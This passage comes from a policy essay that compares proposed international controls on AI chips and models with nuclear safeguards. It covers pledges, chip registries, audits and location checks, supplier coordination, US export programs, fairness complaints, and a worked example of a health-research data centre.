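| Belfield | Advanced chips, with help on skills and computing | To follow the agency's standards and track their chips | Chip registry, data-centre reports and audits | No large purchases until the country complies |
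| Dennis and colleagues | Resources, access or money | Varies, and may include safety standards | Varies with the arrangement | Varies, and suppliers can withdraw cloud computing |

### What the promise would forbid

India's pledge did not explicitly rule out a nuclear explosion, and the AI proposals are not much more exact. The IAEA's statute forbids help that furthers "any military purpose". Belfield's adaptation for AI replaces this with a duty to ensure that advanced AI is not developed or deployed "in an unsafe or insecure manner". A government could honestly consider its own cyber-weapon safe and secure. The proposed AI agency's detailed standards would have to close this gap, and O'Keefe concedes that their content is still undecided.

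A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument. Belfield reports that 10²⁶ computing operations had become the usual threshold at which governments gave a training run extra scrutiny. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about a fifth of that. Governments use a threshold based on computation rather than danger because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. But as training methods improve, a developer may be able to build an equally dangerous model with less computation.

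*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Hatz and a co-author, argues that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent on which to base a bargain. It suggests "if-then commitments" as one alternative, under which the parties agree beforehand which capabilities are dangerous, and developers carry on freely unless tests show that a model has one of them.

A commitment that depends on what a model can do, whatever its owner's purpose, would answer India's argument. American officials tried to read India's promise this way in 1970, fourteen years too late. OpenAI's Critical level for computer security is already a trigger of this kind, although OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached it. The parties would still have to agree on what happens when a model reaches the trigger. A complete ban would take useful tools from defenders, so the parties might instead let the owner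 offer the model only as a hosted service to vetted users.

Suppliers could also forbid particular acts, as they did in 1978 with nuclear explosive devices. An AI pledge could rule out breaking into a computer system without its owner's consent, or making a pathogen more contagious. The consent condition matters because defenders regularly attack their own systems to test them.

A pledge also has to cover what the recipient makes with the supplied item. For AI, this means models trained on the supplied chips, copies of those models, and further models trained on their answers. Bhabha's objection to extending controls down such a chain is stronger for AI than it was for plutonium, because most of the later models would be harmless. A pledge that covered only models with dangerous capabilities the parties had agreed on would be easier to accept and to check.

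### What inspectors could see

Belfield would start by tracking advanced chips. Each would have its own identity number, and companies would report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to begin. Auditors would then check chips at random. If 1 per cent of a data centre's chips are missing, an auditor who checks for 300 of the centre's chips has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If 10 per cent are missing, 30 checks give about the same chance.

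Auditors could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip 2,000 km farther away than its owner claims must take at least 20 milliseconds longer to reply. Belfield gives the extra delay for a chip moved from Europe to China as a few microseconds, but that corresponds to less than a kilometre. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has extracted its secret key.

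These checks establish where the chips are, but not what they are doing. Belfield describes another test that sends challenges to random chips to find out whether they are busy. This could expose an unreported training run, but it reveals little at a data centre that is supposed to be busy. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, want to develop hardware that could prove more, for instance that a model had passed certain safety tests, without exposing sensitive information. They think this could allow countries to export chips widely and still have guarantees about their use. O'Keefe cautions that nobody knows how well such devices would withstand a determined and well-funded adversary.

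Hatz and her co-author doubt that anyone can yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe. Baker (2023) studied three types of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* and was more hopeful. He concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those governments had managed before. The two views are compatible because Baker's conclusion applies especially to AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. Counting chips and timing their use is easier than establishing everything a finished model might do.

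At Tuwaitha in Iraq, inspectors missed secret work in buildings next to the ones they visited. Belfield would inspect only the largest data centres, and perhaps only randomly chosen racks of chips within them, to protect trade secrets. This plan would repeat the mistake unless inspectors could also enter neighbouring buildings and ask about undeclared places, as the Additional Protocol allows. A chip registry would give them a reason to ask. If the records showed that a company had bought 10,000 chips and its data centre held 6,000, inspectors could demand to see the rest.

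The largest training runs would be hard to hide, but a secret site could be far smaller. Belfield expected that a leading run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. If each chip and its cooling take 1.4 kilowatts, 10,000 chips take 14 megawatts, less than 0.3 per cent of that. An unusually large electricity supply helped reveal Iraq's plant at Tarmiya, but many ordinary factories could use 14 megawatts.

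In addition to inspections, O'Keefe expects members to review one another and the most powerful to use their intelligence services. The nuclear record supports him, since an informant exposed Taiwan's secret plant and Iraq's crash plan came to light after a defection. Inspections may also take a long time to develop. The IAEA did not have its model agreement for comprehensive safeguards until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

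### Whether suppliers would keep to common terms

When India was choosing reactors for Tarapur, France offered to supply them without safeguards. AI suppliers would face less of such competition, at least at first. Belfield reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. If these countries agreed on terms, a buyer who refused those terms would have few good alternatives.

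China is the main uncertainty. O'Keefe thinks his plan would be seriously weaker if China built an independent chip industry and did not join, and Belfield expects that an AI agency would probably begin without China. Hatz and her co-author argue that global competition makes it hard for the leading countries to commit credibly to safety. They also fear that chip restrictions could deepen the division between blocs and provoke an AI arms race.

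Even when acting alone, the United States has not kept to one set of terms for chip exports. The Trump administration repealed the "diffusion rule", a Biden-era plan that sorted countries into tiers for these exports. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended replacing it with another tier system that would treat India, Israel and Poland better, along with more effort against smuggling to China. It also recommended that Washington use chips as leverage in deals with countries that might side with either the United States or China.

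The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are two of the most important buyers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States keep working with them on secure data centres, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking it in computing power. Inspectors can check such a limit fairly easily by counting chips. But the limit protects the supplier's lead and does not prevent misuse, since a country far behind the United States could still have enough chips to do harm.

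Gulf buyers may also become suppliers. Dennis and colleagues describe a $1 billion digital program for Kenya in which Microsoft is working with G42, an Emirati company. Since 1978, nuclear buyers have had to ask the supplier before passing items on. An AI agreement would need a similar clause, and it would also have to cover renting out chips over the internet, because those chips would never cross a border.

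The American AI Exports Program promotes sales more widely. Groups of companies offer complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. In *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce promised approved groups priority in export-licence reviews, better access to federal credit and diplomatic help in selling to "trusted foreign buyers". By mid-November the department had chosen the first 33 packages and planned to accept applications for specific deals from 30 November, according to the Chinese news report *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (财联社, 2026).

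According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, officials choosing among proposals consider export controls, the intended use and cybersecurity, and they exclude companies based in China or under Chinese control. These entry conditions do not in themselves give anyone a right to audit a data centre after the sale or to withdraw what it received. Any such right would have to come from the export licence or the contract.

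Officials also favour proposals for markets where buyers are choosing between American and Chinese technology. This makes commercial sense, but it directs American support towards the customers who can most easily refuse American conditions. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned against using the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Washington would then be granting faster licences and cheaper credit and getting nothing in return.

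The US government has been both promoting and restricting exports. In August 2026 the State Department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). A licence lets the government set conditions for each sale, but it doesn't bind other suppliers to them.

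China's Global AI Governance Initiative also includes support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries and access to AI products, according to Dennis and colleagues. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Chinese institutions led in writing, adds that China has published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. These are policy statements, and terms on diversion, audit and withdrawal would be in the contracts for particular projects. O'Keefe expected Chinese technological aid to come with fewer conditions than his club would impose. If it does, American suppliers will have to choose, as Canada did in the 1950s, between accepting weaker terms and losing the customer.

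### The complaint about unequal terms

Belfield acknowledges that critics could fault his chip agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing countries into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. The World Internet Conference report accuses some countries of seeking strategic advantage through export controls, and argues that the controls have not stopped AI from spreading but have made other countries less willing to cooperate on safety.

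Recipients also have practical reasons for distrust. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could plan its services around foreign AI and then lose access if the supplier changed its mind. A supplier might also forbid the country to develop competing models, or require it to use one company's cloud. Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 on US government orders, and customers around the world lost access to them even though they had broken no promises.

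Human rights also support the case for sharing AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which recognises a right to share in scientific advancement "and its benefits". They admit that most uses of AI are not yet necessary for meeting basic rights, though this could change. They also distinguish a claim to benefit from a technology from a right to decide how others govern it, so a supplier could share the benefits and still keep some controls.

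The complaint is stronger against a ban on competing models, which protects the supplier's profits, than against a ban on making pathogens more contagious, which protects everyone, including the recipient's own people. Suppliers would have a better answer to it if they accepted the same inspections as recipients, which the nuclear powers of 1956 did not. O'Keefe's plan is fairer than the 1956 arrangement because it would require the leading AI states to regulate their own developers and would let recipients help write the terms.

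### A data centre for health research

Suppose a supplier provides a country with 10,000 advanced chips so that its scientists can analyse medical scans, look for new medicines and forecast epidemics. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when training a model, roughly the same as Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022. Suppose also that adapting an existing model takes 1 per cent of the computation that went into GPT-4. The table shows how long each job would take if the data centre did nothing else.

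| Chips | Adapting an existing model | Training a model like GPT-4 | Reaching 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 days | 19 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 hours | 58 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 29 days |

The chips do not meet the first condition. Someone supplied with only 1,000 of them would be slow to train a powerful model from scratch, but could still adapt a downloaded model for attacks within a week. Belfield describes chips with deliberately slow connections between them, which users could not easily combine for a large training run, but these would also do little to prevent small jobs.

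A promise to use shared AI for "health research" is too vague. A laboratory that makes an influenza virus more contagious to study vaccines could claim to be doing health research, just as India claimed that its nuclear explosion was peaceful. The agreement should name the forbidden work and require the operators to declare any large training run in advance. It should also bar them from renting chips to outsiders without the supplier's consent, and cover copies of the models they train.

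If the operators secretly diverted a quarter of the chips, training a model like GPT-4 would take them almost eight months. Monthly reports could reveal the work in time if inspectors could compare them with the machines' own records. Adapting an existing model would take a little over two days, so the next monthly report would come too late, and the supplier would need continuous monitoring to catch it. That monitoring would also have to avoid exposing patients' records, which is a good reason to develop hardware that can prove what kind of work a chip has done without revealing the data.

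Inspectors would also need to look beyond the declared building, in case the operators had moved some of the chips. The theft of a model would be harder to detect, because someone could carry its weights away on a disk, as Khan carried off centrifuge designs, and leave every chip in place.

If the supplier found a breach, it could refuse to send new chips or software. It could do more if the chips needed a regularly renewed electronic certificate to keep working, an idea that Belfield also describes. Letting the certificate lapse would stop the secret work, but it would also stop the analysis of patients' scans. The supplier might therefore hesitate, and the recipient might count on that. The two sides could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand that a breach would first suspend research and leave patient care running. The other main suppliers would have to agree not to replace what the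 first had withdrawn. None of these measures could recover weights that had already been taken out of the building.

The supplier could avoid much of this by keeping the chips in its own data centre and letting the scientists use them remotely. But the country would depend on a foreign government's goodwill and a good internet connection, and in 2023 only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online. Many hospitals would do better to run small, specialised programs for reading scans on their own machines and use hosted chips for research that requires training new models. The local programs would keep working through a dispute with the supplier or a power cut at its data centre.
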